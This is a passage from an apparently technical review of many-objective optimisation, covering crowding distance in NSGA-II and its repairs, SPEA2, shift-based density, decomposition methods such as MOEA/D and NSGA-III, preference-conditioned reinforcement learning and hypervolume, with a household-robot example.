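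The proof relies on ties between candidates' scores. With 40 bits and four objectives, each block has 20 bits and the front has 21² = 441 points. A population of 1,764, four times the size of the front, gives a combined pool of 3,528 parents and offspring. Each objective has only 21 possible scores, so sorting the pool by one objective produces at most 21 runs of equal scores. A candidate inside a run has neighbours with the same score, so its gap is zero. Only the two candidates at the ends of a run can have a positive gap, which makes at most 42 per objective and 168 in all.

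The remaining 3,360 or more candidates have a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II removes 1,764 of them at random. A point on the front with only one copy among them has at least an even chance of being lost, and a point with two copies has about one chance in four. Since the population is at most a fixed multiple of the front, many points have only a few copies, and a fixed share of those points disappears. This loss doesn't depend on how the algorithm creates its offspring, so even if the pool contained the whole front, the next selection would almost certainly lose part of it.

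In experiments on this 40-bit problem, Zheng and Doerr used populations from 4 to 256 times the size of the front, the largest with 112,896 members. Coverage rose at first and then levelled off, and larger populations helped only slightly. In the three-objective version, with a population 16 times the size of the front, parents and offspring together covered an average of 291 of the 441 points after 1,000 rounds. GSEMO, a very simple algorithm with no diversity rule, found all 441 points of the four-objective front after about 88,000 evaluations on average, while the smallest NSGA-II runs used about 1.8 million and did not cover the front. GSEMO keeps one solution for every non-dominated return vector it has found, however many there are.

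These results show that the loss of ranking by dominance is not the only reason NSGA-II fails with many objectives. On OneMinMax, no candidate dominates another, even with two objectives. NSGA-II still finds the whole two-objective front in an expected number of rounds of order n log n if the population is at least four times as large as the front. It starts to fail at three objectives, but dominance is no less useful there than with two, so it cannot explain the failure.

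Real problems have many bad solutions, unlike OneMinMax, so Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024), in *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, studied a benchmark on which most solutions are dominated. Its objectives count the ones at the start of each block and the zeros at the end. They proved a similar exponential bound for even numbers of objectives from four upwards. NSGA-II copies the optimal solutions it already has faster than it discovers new ones. The first layer therefore grows larger than the population size while a fixed fraction of the front is still unexplored, and NSGA-II then starts removing solutions at random, as on OneMinMax. In their experiments, changing how NSGA-II selects parents or adding recombination made almost no difference. Flipping exactly one bit per offspring covered much more of the front, though not all of it, and they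 have no explanation for this.

The proofs do not carry over directly to continuous scores, where ties are rare and nearly every candidate has a positive crowding distance. The five-candidate example still applies because it depends on distant neighbours, not ties. The two faults can occur separately. Zheng and Doerr discuss an earlier variant of the crowding distance, by Fortin and Parizeau, that handles repeated scores differently. They note that it solves three-objective OneMinMax but still ranks the example's isolated candidate last.

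### Measuring distance on all objectives at once

A direct repair is to measure each gap across all the objectives. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) defines such a measure, called the truthful crowding distance. It still sorts the candidates on each objective. In each sorted list, it takes the distance from a candidate to the nearest of all the candidates ranked above it. This distance is the sum of the differences on every objective, each divided by that objective's range. A candidate's truthful crowding distance is the total over all lists, or infinity if the candidate is at the top of any list. Candidates with identical scores must appear in the same order in every list.

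In the five-candidate example, the isolated candidate is now 202/101 = 2 away from its nearest neighbour in each of the four lists, so its total is 8 instead of 0.08. The order of ties determines which of the other candidates are at the top of a list. In three of the four possible orders, at least one member of a pair is never at the top and scores about 4, so NSGA-II removes it first. In the fourth order, all four are at the top of some list, and NSGA-II still removes the isolated candidate first. Such cases should matter less in a large population, because at most m candidates can be at the top of a list.

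This rule gives a positive distance to exactly one candidate for each distinct return vector and zero to its copies. If the population is at least as large as the largest possible set of mutually non-dominated return vectors, selection therefore never has to discard the last copy of a point on the front. Zheng and colleagues use this to prove that NSGA-II with the new rule covers the front of OneMinMax in an expected number of rounds of order nm + m² ln n. They also prove polynomial bounds on the number of rounds for three other benchmark families, including the one with leading ones and trailing zeros. In 20 runs on OneMinMax with four objectives, NSGA-II with the new rule found the whole front with a population no larger than the front. Computing the new distance takes time quadratic in the number of candidates, as does sorting them into layers in general.

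The required population size is a severe limit. With blocks of 20 bits, the front of OneMinMax has 441 points for four objectives, about 4.1 million for ten and 17 trillion for twenty. A bound that is polynomial in the string length for each fixed m can still be too large to be practical when m is large. For populations smaller than the front, Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee only for two-objective OneMinMax. In that case, a version that removes candidates one at a time leaves gaps at most about twice as wide as the best possible.

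### Density estimation in SPEA2

SPEA2, the second version of the Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm, already used distances across all objectives when Zitzler, Laumanns and Thiele introduced it in 2001. When it has too many non-dominated candidates, it repeatedly removes the one closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by the distance to the second nearest, then the third, and so on. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (Doerr, Krejca and Stanković, 2025) proves that, for any number of objectives, this procedure keeps the numbers of copies of different return vectors balanced, so a vector with few copies is not lost by chance while others have many. The paper's new bounds on running time cover only two objectives and again require a population at least as large as the front.

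When SPEA2 has too few non-dominated candidates, it fills the remaining places with dominated ones, using a cruder measure to choose among them. If candidates have equal dominance rank, it compares only their distances to their k-th nearest neighbours, where k is about the square root of the pool size. If k + 1 candidates form a tight cluster, all of them have a small k-th distance, so SPEA2 can delete the whole cluster in one round.

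Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2026), in *SPEA2+*, show how badly this can slow the search on a two-objective benchmark whose front has only two points, the string of all ones and the string of all zeros. After finding one of them, SPEA2 keeps losing the candidates that would lead to the other. With a population of constant size and no duplicates allowed, its expected time to find both is exponential. Their variant, SPEA2+, needs only polynomial time because it removes dominated candidates one at a time and compares all their distances. On strings of 80 bits with populations of up to 25, SPEA2 found both points in fewer than 10% of runs within 512,000 evaluations, while SPEA2+ and NSGA-II always succeeded. However, this repair changes only how the algorithm treats dominated candidates, which are few in a many-objective population, so it does little for the problem that the truthful crowding distance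 addresses.

### Making poor solutions look crowded

Every OneMinMax solution is already on the front, so the problem cannot be used to test whether a repaired rule helps a population get there. On other problems, measuring isolation accurately may lead an algorithm to keep the wrong candidates. For example, the clumsy robot that breaks 50 vases a year is isolated, so SPEA2 and the truthful crowding distance would both tend to keep it.

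Li, Yang and Liu's *Shift-Based Density Estimation for Pareto-Based Algorithms in Many-Objective Optimization* reports results that fit this concern. On six of seven DTLZ problems with ten objectives, SPEA2 ended with a larger error than NSGA-II, even though SPEA2 has the better measure of distance. The paper proposes a repair called shift-based density estimation. Before measuring how crowded a candidate is, the method takes each other candidate that scores better on some objective and moves it to the first candidate's score on that objective. Only the objectives on which the first candidate is ahead then contribute to the distance.

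In their example with two objectives to be minimised, a candidate at (10, 17) has neighbours at (1, 18) and (11, 6), about 9 and 11 units away. The shift moves them to (10, 18) and (11, 17), each 1 unit away, so the candidate looks crowded. It beats each neighbour by only 1 on one objective and trails by 9 or 11 on the other. The clumsy robot would look crowded too, because its only advantage is a slight one in obeying stop commands.

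Li and colleagues added the shift to NSGA-II, SPEA2 and PESA-II, an algorithm that measures crowding by counting the candidates in each cell of a grid. They ran each algorithm for 100,000 evaluations with a population of 200, on ten problems with 4, 6 and 10 objectives each. The shift improved the average result over 30 runs in 24 of the 30 cases for NSGA-II, and in 29 cases each for SPEA2 and PESA-II. The table gives the average distance from points on the front to the nearest solution found for three of the ten-objective problems. DTLZ3 has the same front as DTLZ2 but also has a vast number of local optima where a search can get stuck.

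| Problem | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with shift | SPEA2 | SPEA2 with shift | PESA-II | PESA-II with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 192 | 0.10 | 28.0 | 0.16 |
| DTLZ2 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DTLZ3 | 593 | 380 | 1,526 | 0.49 | 304 | 1.22 |

The shift helps NSGA-II much less because the crowding distance still considers each objective separately. Li and colleagues give the example of four candidates, (1, 1, 1), (0, 10, 2), (2, 0, 10) and (10, 2, 0), with all scores to be minimised. The first is far from the others and by far the best compromise, yet it has the worst crowding distance with or without the shift. On DTLZ3, changing SPEA2's diversity rule while keeping dominance reduced its error by a factor of about 3,000. This is strong evidence that the diversity rule matters on continuous problems, which the theorem does not cover. The results also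 show that NSGA-II needs to measure isolation correctly as well as stop favouring isolated solutions that are poor.

SPEA2 with the shift also did well against five other algorithms. It had the smallest error on 9 of 21 DTLZ cases and the largest hypervolume on 8 of 9 travelling-salesperson cases. One competitor, which uses ε-dominance, was more accurate on DTLZ2 with six and ten objectives. Another, by Adra and Fleming, switches the diversity rule off whenever the population is spread more widely than the front. On DTLZ3 with ten objectives, it ended far from the front, with an error of 237, which suggests that switching the rule off selectively is not a reliable substitute for improving it.

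The shift gives up some of the neutrality that repairing the diversity rule was meant to preserve. In the last section, robot B led robot A by 0.1 on the tenth objective but trailed it by 6 on each of the other nine. When we judge B, the shift puts A only 0.1 away, but when we judge A, it puts B 18 away, so B looks crowded and A does not. If the designer measured the tenth objective in units a thousand times smaller, B's lead would become 100 and A would look crowded instead. As with widened dominance, the outcome depends on how the designer scales the objectives.

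### Removing outliers before rescaling

The usual way to make scales comparable is to divide each objective by its range in the current population. Liu, Zhu and Li (2021), in *Solving many-objective optimization problems by a Pareto-based evolutionary algorithm*, show how a single dominance-resistant solution can distort this scaling. Suppose we are minimising two objectives and the population contains (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) and the very poor (100, 0). Dividing by the ranges turns (100, 0) into (1, 0), which looks as good as (0, 1). The other four then score below 0.01 on the first objective, so the differences between them on it almost vanish.

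Their algorithm, PMEA, removes such outliers before rescaling. It adds up each candidate's scores and removes any candidate whose sum exceeds the upper quartile of these sums by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. If the middle half of the sums runs from 42.5 to 55.5, for example, the limit is 75. PMEA then selects the candidate with the lowest rescaled sum and penalizes others that lie in nearly the same direction by temporarily setting them aside, so that the next choice comes from a different part of the front. It limits how many candidates it sets aside so that enough remain to fill the population.

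Liu and colleagues tested PMEA on 25 problems, each with 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 objectives, for 125 cases in all. PMEA was significantly better than SPEA2 with the shift in 79 cases and worse in 44. They attribute the weaker results of SPEA2 with the shift on one family of problems mainly to objectives with different scales.

Removing outliers made little difference overall. Compared with the same algorithm without that step, the full version was better in 23 cases, worse in 14 and not significantly different in 88. Most of its advantage over SPEA2 must therefore come from the rest of the algorithm, probably the penalty mechanism. The step did harm on WFG1 and WFG2, where most solutions gather near the best values and a few useful ones lie far away, because it removed those few as outliers. This is another instance of the conflict between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving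 the edges of the front.

### How much dominance still contributes

If nearly all selections depend on the repaired diversity rule, a search may not need dominance. Liu, Wang and Huang (2017), in *A Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm with Angle-Based Selection and Shift-Based Density Estimation*, built an algorithm that never checks dominance. It repeatedly finds the two candidates that lie in the most similar directions and deletes the one that looks more crowded after the shift. On problems with up to 15 objectives, it was highly competitive with seven other algorithms.

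This works partly because the shift already contains dominance as an extreme case. If candidate A dominates candidate B, B is not better on any objective, so the shift moves A to B's position and the distance between them becomes zero. If B is slightly better on just one objective, the distance is small. Shift-based density estimation therefore works much like the looser relations in the last section, even though Li and colleagues apply it after dominance. The truthful crowding distance, by contrast, only corrects the measurement of isolation and leaves the comparison of quality to dominance, so it gives a population that is still far from the front no additional guidance towards it.

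## The case for searching along fixed directions

An approach called decomposition splits a many-objective problem into many single-objective ones, each for a different trade-off. It ranks candidates separately on each problem, whereas dominance and a diversity rule are used together to put the whole population in one order. One search might look for a household robot that compromises evenly between its five objectives, and another for a robot that gives up some usefulness to break fewer things. In *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Based on Adversarial Decomposition*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2017) write that decomposition is popular because any two candidates can be ranked on each smaller problem, however many objectives there are, and because the computation needed to compare them grows only modestly with the number of objectives.

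### Scoring a candidate for one trade-off

These methods usually minimise, so fᵢ here is a cost on objective i and smaller is better. The ideal point z* lists the best value found so far on each objective. Each trade-off has a weight vector w, which also defines a ray, or reference direction, starting at z*. Three functions are in common use:

- Weighted sum: w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ
- Tchebycheff: the largest of the values wᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ*)
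- Penalty-based boundary intersection (PBI): d₁ + θd₂

In the third, d₁ = (f − z*)·w/‖w‖ is the candidate's distance from the ideal point measured along the ray, and d₂ = ‖f − z* − d₁w/‖w‖‖ is its distance from the ray. The penalty θ, usually 5, sets the weight on d₂. Some versions of the Tchebycheff function divide by the weights, which places the best solution on the ray.

The three robots from the start of the report show the difference. We subtract each score from 10 so that lower is better, use (0, 0) as the ideal point, and set both weights to 0.5.

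| Robot | Costs | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | PBI with θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | (0, 8) | 4 | 4 | 33.9 |
| Balanced | (5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Careful | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 | 33.9 |

The balanced robot scores best under the Tchebycheff and PBI functions, but not under any weighted sum. With θ = 0, PBI gives the same order as the weighted sum. In this example, the balanced robot scores best once θ exceeds 0.25.

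Improvements can be hard to find even with a complete ranking. Suppose a solution already lies on its ray, and a small random change is equally likely to move its objective values in any direction. The share of changes that improve the solution depends on the function used to rank solutions.

| Function | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 10 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 50% | 50% | 50% |
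| PBI, θ = 0.1 | 47% | 45% | 39% |
| Tchebycheff | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| PBI, θ = 5 | 6% | 1% | 1 in 18 million |

When a solution is on its ray, the Tchebycheff function improves only if every objective value falls, so the share of small changes that help is the same as under Pareto dominance. Away from the ray, only the largest weighted objective value has to fall, so half of all small changes help. The Tchebycheff function therefore makes it easy to move a solution towards its ray, but moving it along the ray is as hard as under Pareto dominance.

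Experiments fit this pattern. *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Based on Dominance and Decomposition* (Li, Deb and colleagues, 2015) cites results on knapsack problems in which the weighted sum and PBI with θ = 0.1 outperformed the Tchebycheff function and PBI with θ = 5. A large penalty θ works well on the DTLZ benchmarks, because changing only the distance variables moves a solution straight along its ray.

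### How MOEA/D works

The best-known decomposition algorithm is MOEA/D, which Zhang and Li introduced in 2007. Before the search, it fixes N weight vectors and lists the closest others for each, typically 20 in all. Each weight vector holds one solution, so the population also has N members. The algorithm then visits the weight vectors in turn:

1. Pick parents from the solutions held by the current vector's neighbours, and recombine and mutate them to produce a child.
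2. Update the ideal point if the child has the best value so far on any objective.
3. Compare the child with each neighbour's solution, using that neighbour's own weights.
4. Replace every solution that the child beats.

Choosing parents from neighbours avoids the problem, described earlier, of recombining solutions that have little in common. Neighbouring weight vectors should have similar solutions.

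*Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes* (Ishibuchi, Setoguchi and colleagues, 2017) describes two weaknesses in the replacement step. The algorithm may discard a child that is excellent for a distant weight vector, because it never compares the child with that vector's solution. A child may also beat many neighbours at once, so that copies of it fill the neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Later algorithms instead find the ray nearest to the child and let the child replace at most one solution there.

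### Counting the directions

The usual way to spread the weight vectors is to place them on a lattice. Each weight is a multiple of 1/H, and the weights in each vector add up to one. This gives C(H + m − 1, m − 1) vectors, the number of ways to share H equal parts among m objectives. With H = 12, the lattice has 91 vectors for three objectives and 293,930 for ten.

Reducing H makes the number of vectors manageable but leaves few or none in the interior of the lattice. A vector lies in the interior only if every weight is at least 1/H, and m such weights can add up to one only if H is at least m. With ten objectives and H = 10, the only interior vector among the 92,378 is the one with equal weights. With H = 3, there are 220 vectors, and each has at least seven weights equal to zero. A ray with seven zero weights leads toward a solution with the best possible value on seven objectives at once,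 and such a solution may not exist.

NSGA-III, the successor to NSGA-II that Deb and Jain published in 2014, adds a second, inner layer of directions. To form this layer, it builds another lattice and moves each vector halfway towards equal weights by replacing wᵢ with (wᵢ + 1/m)/2. For ten objectives, it usually uses H = 3 for the outer layer and H = 2 for the inner layer, giving 220 + 55 = 275 directions.

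Even this set has no direction for an evenly balanced solution. Its most balanced vectors have two weights of 0.3 and eight of 0.05, and their rays are 45° from the equal-weight ray. *Empirical Investigations of Reference Point Based Methods* adds that, with a very large number of objectives, each direction also needs its own varied group of candidates to provide enough selection pressure. One solution per direction may therefore be too few.

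### NSGA-III and its relatives

NSGA-III accepts whole layers until one no longer fits, as NSGA-II does, but then selects from that layer by direction instead of crowding distance:

1. Rescale each objective to (fᵢ − best)/(worst − best), where "worst" is an estimate of the worst value on the front. This makes objectives with different units comparable.
2. Assign each candidate to the ray nearest to it.
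3. Count how many accepted candidates each ray already has. This number is its niche count.
4. Take the ray with the lowest niche count and accept one of its candidates from the critical layer. If the count is zero, accept the candidate closest to the ray.
5. Repeat until the population is full, skipping rays with no candidates left.

The last three steps do not use distance from the front, so when almost every candidate is non-dominated, little pushes the population towards the front. Suppose candidates (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.91) are both assigned to the ray with equal weights. Neither dominates the other, although the second is much better on two objectives and only slightly worse on the third. NSGA-III accepts the first because it lies exactly on the ray. PBI also prefers the first with θ = 5, but prefers the second with θ = 1.

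Two related algorithms add a stronger pull towards the front. θ-DEA ranks the candidates on each ray by PBI. MOEA/DD, the hybrid that Li and colleagues proposed, adds one child at a time and then removes one solution, chosen first by dominance layer, then by how crowded each ray's region is, and finally by PBI. It keeps a solution that is alone in its region, even if that solution is in the worst layer. In Li and colleagues' tests, with up to 15 objectives, MOEA/DD outperformed four other algorithms on the unconstrained problems.

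Algorithms that search along fixed directions do much better than NSGA-II on the standard benchmarks. Ishibuchi and colleagues measured the average distance from random points on the front to the nearest solution on ten-objective DTLZ2. Over 101 runs, it averaged 2.15 for NSGA-II and about 0.46 for MOEA/D with PBI, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA.

Most of the remaining 0.46 comes from the spacing between directions. On the 15-objective version, MOEA/D with PBI has a reported average error of only 0.006, measured from the target points. Its solutions nearly coincide with those points, but a few hundred points still leave wide gaps in a front with this many dimensions.

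### Guarantees for NSGA-III

NSGA-III also avoids the exponential running time proved for NSGA-II on OneMinMax, where every string is optimal. Wietheger and Doerr proved this first for three objectives in 2023, and Opris and others extended the result to more than three in 2024. The main step is to show that NSGA-III never loses a point on the front after finding it.

*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2026) states two conditions for this guarantee. The population must be at least as large as the largest possible set of mutually non-dominated return vectors, which for OneMinMax is the whole front. The lattice must also have at least 2m^(3/2) divisions for each unit of the largest possible score, so that different return vectors do not share a ray.

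For 40 bits and four objectives, the condition on the lattice requires H = 320, or about 5.6 million directions. The algorithm can skip rays that have no candidates, but this is still far more than the few hundred directions used in practice. The condition on population size is the same as for the truthful crowding distance, so ten objectives with blocks of the same length again require millions of members. The theorems show that directions fix the fault in the crowding distance, but they do not explain why a population of 276 works on ten-objective benchmarks.

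The same paper proves that, for a fixed number of objectives, NSGA-III covers the front of OneMinMax in an expected number of generations of order n ln n × (front size)/(population size). The bound holds when the population is at least as large as the front and at most a constant times √(ln n) times as large. Within that range, doubling the population halves the bound on generations.

For two objectives, a matching lower bound shows this is the true rate. NSGA-III needs fewer generations than NSGA-II by a factor of order μ/n, where μ is the population size. NSGA-II chooses at random among candidates with a crowding distance of zero, whereas NSGA-III takes candidates from the rays in turn, which keeps the numbers of copies even. Opris had already shown in 2025 that NSGA-III can beat NSGA-II on OneJumpZeroJump, a two-objective problem with local optima.

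Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, extends the analysis of OneJumpZeroJump to any even number of objectives up to n/2. To reach some parts of its front by mutation alone, the algorithm must flip k particular bits at once. The expected number of generations without recombination is then of order

m²n ln(n/m) + m·nᵏ(1 + 2n/m)^(m/2)/μ

The population must now be at least twice (1 + 2n/m)^(m/2), partly because this version of NSGA-III fills some places at random. Recombination can assemble the k bits from different parents. The paper proves that recombination gives an exponential speed-up in some cases where k is nearly proportional to n and the number of objectives grows no faster than ln n.

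### When the front does not match the lattice

The main objection to fixed directions is that their success depends on the shape of the front. For three objectives, the lattice forms a triangle with all the weight on one objective at each corner. The fronts of the benchmarks DTLZ1 to DTLZ4, and of WFG4 to WFG9 from another common family, have the same triangular outline after rescaling, so every ray crosses the front.

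To test how much this matters, Ishibuchi and colleagues multiplied every objective of 13 benchmark problems by −1, which turns most of the triangular fronts upside down. They compared eight algorithms on the original and inverted problems with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives, which gave 52 cases of each kind. θ-DEA had the best average hypervolume in 27 of the original cases but only 6 of the inverted ones. NSGA-III was best in 19 of the inverted cases.

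The table gives their results for DTLZ2 with ten objectives. Error is the average distance from points on the front to the nearest solution, after rescaling. The researchers measured hypervolume from a distant reference point, which gives more weight to solutions near the edges of the front.

| Algorithm | Error, original | Error, inverted | Hypervolume, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOEA/DD | 0.46 | 0.51 | 27.0 |
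| MOEA/D with PBI | 0.46 | 0.45 | 28.0 |
| θ-DEA | 0.46 | 0.46 | 33.4 |
| NSGA-III | 0.47 | 0.42 | 46.1 |
| MOEA/D with Tchebycheff | 0.53 | 0.55 | 64.6 |
| MOEA/D with weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.46 | 76.3 |
| NSGA-II | 2.15 | 0.38 | 78.1 |

When the problem is inverted, NSGA-II goes from last place to first. The weighted sum also improves, because the inverted front bulges towards the ideal point, which lets weighted sums reach its middle.

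Most or all of the lattice directions can miss an inverted front. If the front is flat, each corner has one objective at its best value, 0, and all the others at their worst, 1. The objective values at every point on the front then add up to m − 1, with none above 1, so a ray crosses the interior only if all its weights are below 1/(m − 1). For three objectives the limit is 1/2, and only 10 of the 91 directions qualify. For five objectives, all 210 directions normally used miss the front. For ten objectives the limit is 1/9, and all 275 directions miss because each has at least one weight of 0.3 or more.

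How an algorithm handles unused directions affects its result. MOEA/D still assigns a solution to each one, and these solutions cluster on the boundary. NSGA-III and θ-DEA leave the unused directions empty and assign several solutions to the directions that do cross the front. θ-DEA chooses these extra solutions by PBI, so they are nearly identical. NSGA-III chooses them at random and gets more variety, so its better results on inverted problems are partly accidental.

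The inverted fronts in this experiment are also much larger, and spreading the population out now helps it approach the front, which favours NSGA-II. However, two other results suggest that the mismatch in shape causes the difficulty. An earlier test by Jain and Deb inverted DTLZ1 without changing the size of its front, and NSGA-III had the same difficulty with three and five objectives. A version of MOEA/D that pushes solutions away from the worst values, instead of pulling them towards the ideal point, also covered the three-objective inverted front well with the same 91 weight vectors.

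Fronts that match the lattice may be less realistic than those that don't. Ishibuchi and colleagues note that on a matching front, any m − 1 objectives can reach their best values together. The household robot has one such corner, because a robot that never moves is perfectly safe and completely useless. Another corner would be a robot that is as useful as possible, never bumps into anyone, never leaks information and always stops when told, but breaks as many things as possible. *Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* (2019) reports inverted triangular fronts for the test problems it examined with independently generated objectives.

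### Changing the directions during the search

One reply is to keep two populations, as Wu and colleagues do. PBI pulls one towards the ideal point, and a Tchebycheff-like function pushes the other away from the worst values. On a front that bulges towards the ideal point, the first population gathers near the centre and the second fills the space between the centre and the edges. The algorithm pairs solutions from the two populations that cover similar regions and lets each pair supply at most one parent, to avoid searching the same region twice. It was competitive with nine other algorithms on 130 test cases.

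Another reply is to move the directions to fit the front, as *What Weights Work for You?* (2017) does. An adaptive version of NSGA-III, for example, deletes directions that attract no solutions and creates new ones near those that attract several. When Ishibuchi and colleagues wrote, nobody had evaluated it with eight or more objectives. They warn that the shape of a front is much harder to discover with many objectives than with two or three. The algorithm has to infer that shape from its own population, and a few hundred points give little information about a nine-dimensional surface.

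Adapting the directions can also reduce accuracy on some fronts. In the tests by Zheng, Deng and Wang described earlier, an algorithm with adaptive directions did well on fronts with gaps but was much less accurate than the best method on connected fronts with large weak boundaries. In 2022, *A collaborative decomposition-based evolutionary algorithm integrating normal and penalty-based boundary intersection* still described existing decomposition methods as quite sensitive to the shape of the front, and proposed combining two kinds of direction.

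### Policies that take a weight vector as input

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea in the networks mentioned earlier, which take a weight vector as input. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random weight vector and rewards the network according to it. After training, the owner enters a weight vector and gets the matching behaviour. What the network learns for one weight vector can help with similar ones.

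As objectives are added, uniform sampling produces fewer weight vectors that strongly favour any particular one. If all weight vectors are equally likely, the chance that a particular objective has more than half the weight is 1/2^(m−1) for m objectives. If an owner cares mainly that the robot stops when told, about 2,500 of 10,000 training episodes would use weights like this owner's with three objectives, 625 with five and only 20 with ten. The network must then generalise from other weights, which works only if the best behaviour changes gradually as the weights change.

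With weighted sums, it often changes abruptly. In a problem with finitely many situations and actions, and with random policies allowed, the front consists of flat faces that meet at corners. A weighted sum usually picks a corner, and a tiny change in the weights can switch it to another. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this with a smoothed Tchebycheff function. Larger returns are better here, and the function to maximise is

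u = −τ ln[exp(w₁(I₁ − V₁)/τ) + … + exp(wₘ(Iₘ − Vₘ)/τ)]

where Iᵢ is at least as large as any achievable return on objective i. When τ is small, u is close to minus the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that each vector of positive weights has exactly one optimal return vector, that this return vector changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the front is optimal for some weights.

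The CMDPI algorithm repeatedly estimates the current returns and gives more weight to the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls. It then improves the policy for those temporary weights while keeping it close to the previous policy. The proofs apply only when the program can list every state and action, and do not cover the neural network version.

Kubo and colleagues tested that version on eight tasks with two to six objectives, with eight runs of two million steps per task. CMDPI had the best average rank on hypervolume among six methods (1.75), followed by PCSAC (3.00), a simpler method with the same smoothed function. The average ranks for expected utility, the average weighted sum over many preferences, were too close to separate the methods clearly.

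Only three of the tasks have more than three objectives, and PCSAC had a larger hypervolume than CMDPI on all of them. On the six-objective task, collecting fruit from a tree, the hypervolume was about 15,500 for PCSAC, 15,200 for CMDPI and 5,300 for training on weighted sums. But on a four-objective moon-landing task, the expected utility was 12.1 for weighted-sum training, −1.1 for PCSAC and −8.6 for CMDPI. The smoothed function therefore helps cover a front with more objectives, but can produce worse policies for owners whose preferences are weighted sums.

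A network can also lose preferences it has already sampled. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common way to reuse data. After an episode, the program replaces the weights it requested with the trade-off the policy achieved, and trains on the episode as if that had been the request. If a hopping robot falls over after a few steps, the program records the balance between speed and energy use in those steps as the desired one. Over many episodes, this trains the network on a narrow range of weights.

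They tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, each with two or three objectives. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and improved it in one. In the harmed combinations, the policy achieved less than 90% of the original utility for 69% of preferences on average. In one combination they examined closely, relabelling all the data caused a collapse but relabelling half did no harm, so keeping some of the original requests was enough to preserve coverage.

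The standard relabelling formula has a separate fault that matters for safety objectives. It sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights, so an objective that is always negative never gets any weight. The household robot's breakages enter with a minus sign, so the formula would train the robot as if no owner cared about them. Bonin and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each objective between its lowest and highest values, but the 19 harmful cases remained. For those, they mixed 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved ones, which restored 16 of the 19 and cut the share of abandoned preferences from 69% to 6%.

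## The case for hypervolume, and the difficulty of comparing fronts

Fixed directions work well only if they suit the shape of the front. A search can avoid them by scoring the whole set of policies with a single number and trying to raise it. The usual score is hypervolume, measured from a chosen bad point called the hypervolume reference point. Each policy dominates a box with the reference point at one corner and the policy's return vector at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover together, counting overlaps once.

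The boxes between the reference point (0, 0) and the brisk (10, 2), balanced (5, 5) and careful (2, 10) robots have areas of 20, 25 and 20, but they overlap and together cover only 45. Without the balanced robot, the other two cover 36, so it contributes 9. The brisk and careful robots contribute 10 each. The balanced robot therefore adds to the hypervolume even though it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the two objectives.

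The main argument for hypervolume is that it always agrees with dominance between sets. Suppose every policy in set B is weakly dominated by some policy in set A, but not the other way round. A's boxes then cover everything that B's boxes cover, plus some volume next to a policy in A that no policy in B weakly dominates. A therefore has the larger hypervolume, as long as every policy beats the reference point on every objective. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) states that only measures based on hypervolume are known to have this property. NSGA-II can end up with a population that an earlier one dominates, but a search that never lets its hypervolume fall cannot.

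Hypervolume also ranks pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Robot A from the section on loosened dominance scored 8 on nine objectives and 5.0 on the tenth, while robot B scored 2 on the nine and 5.1 on the tenth. Measured from zero, A contributes about 671 million to the pair's hypervolume and B contributes 51. This result doesn't require anyone to choose an exchange rate between objectives, and changing the units of an objective would multiply both contributions by the same factor.

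### Selecting by contribution

Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich (2006), in *SMS-EMOA*, built a search algorithm on this idea. In each round, it does the following:

1. Create one child from the population of N.
2. Sort the N + 1 candidates into layers, as NSGA-II does.
3. For each member of the worst layer, calculate how much hypervolume that layer would lose without it.
4. Remove the member whose loss would be smallest.

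With many objectives there is usually only one layer, so nearly every selection decision depends on hypervolume. The algorithm creates one child at a time to limit the computation. An exhaustive search for the best 100 of 200 candidates would have to compare about 9 × 10⁵⁸ subsets, whereas there are only 101 ways to remove one candidate from 101.

Before each selection, the algorithm sets the reference point 1 unit below the worst current score on each objective. The robot with the most breakages then has a box with a side of 1 on that objective, so its contribution depends on its other scores, whereas NSGA-II would have given it an infinite crowding distance. However, 1 unit is large for an objective that ranges from 0 to 0.01 and small for one that ranges from 0 to 1,000, so selection is no longer independent of the units. Beume and colleagues tested the algorithm only on problems with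 two and three objectives.

### The cost of exact computation

Measuring each box is easy, but accounting for the overlaps between them is hard. If every objective is a test scored 1 for failing and 2 for passing, and the reference point is at zero, the hypervolume is the number of possible pass/fail lists that at least one policy equals or dominates. Twenty tests have about a million possible lists, and each additional test doubles that number.

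Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor*, use boxes of this kind to prove that computing one solution's contribution is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the answers to any problem whose answers are easy to check. They had already proved the same for the total hypervolume. Unless P = NP, no exact method for either can therefore run in time polynomial in the number of objectives and points.

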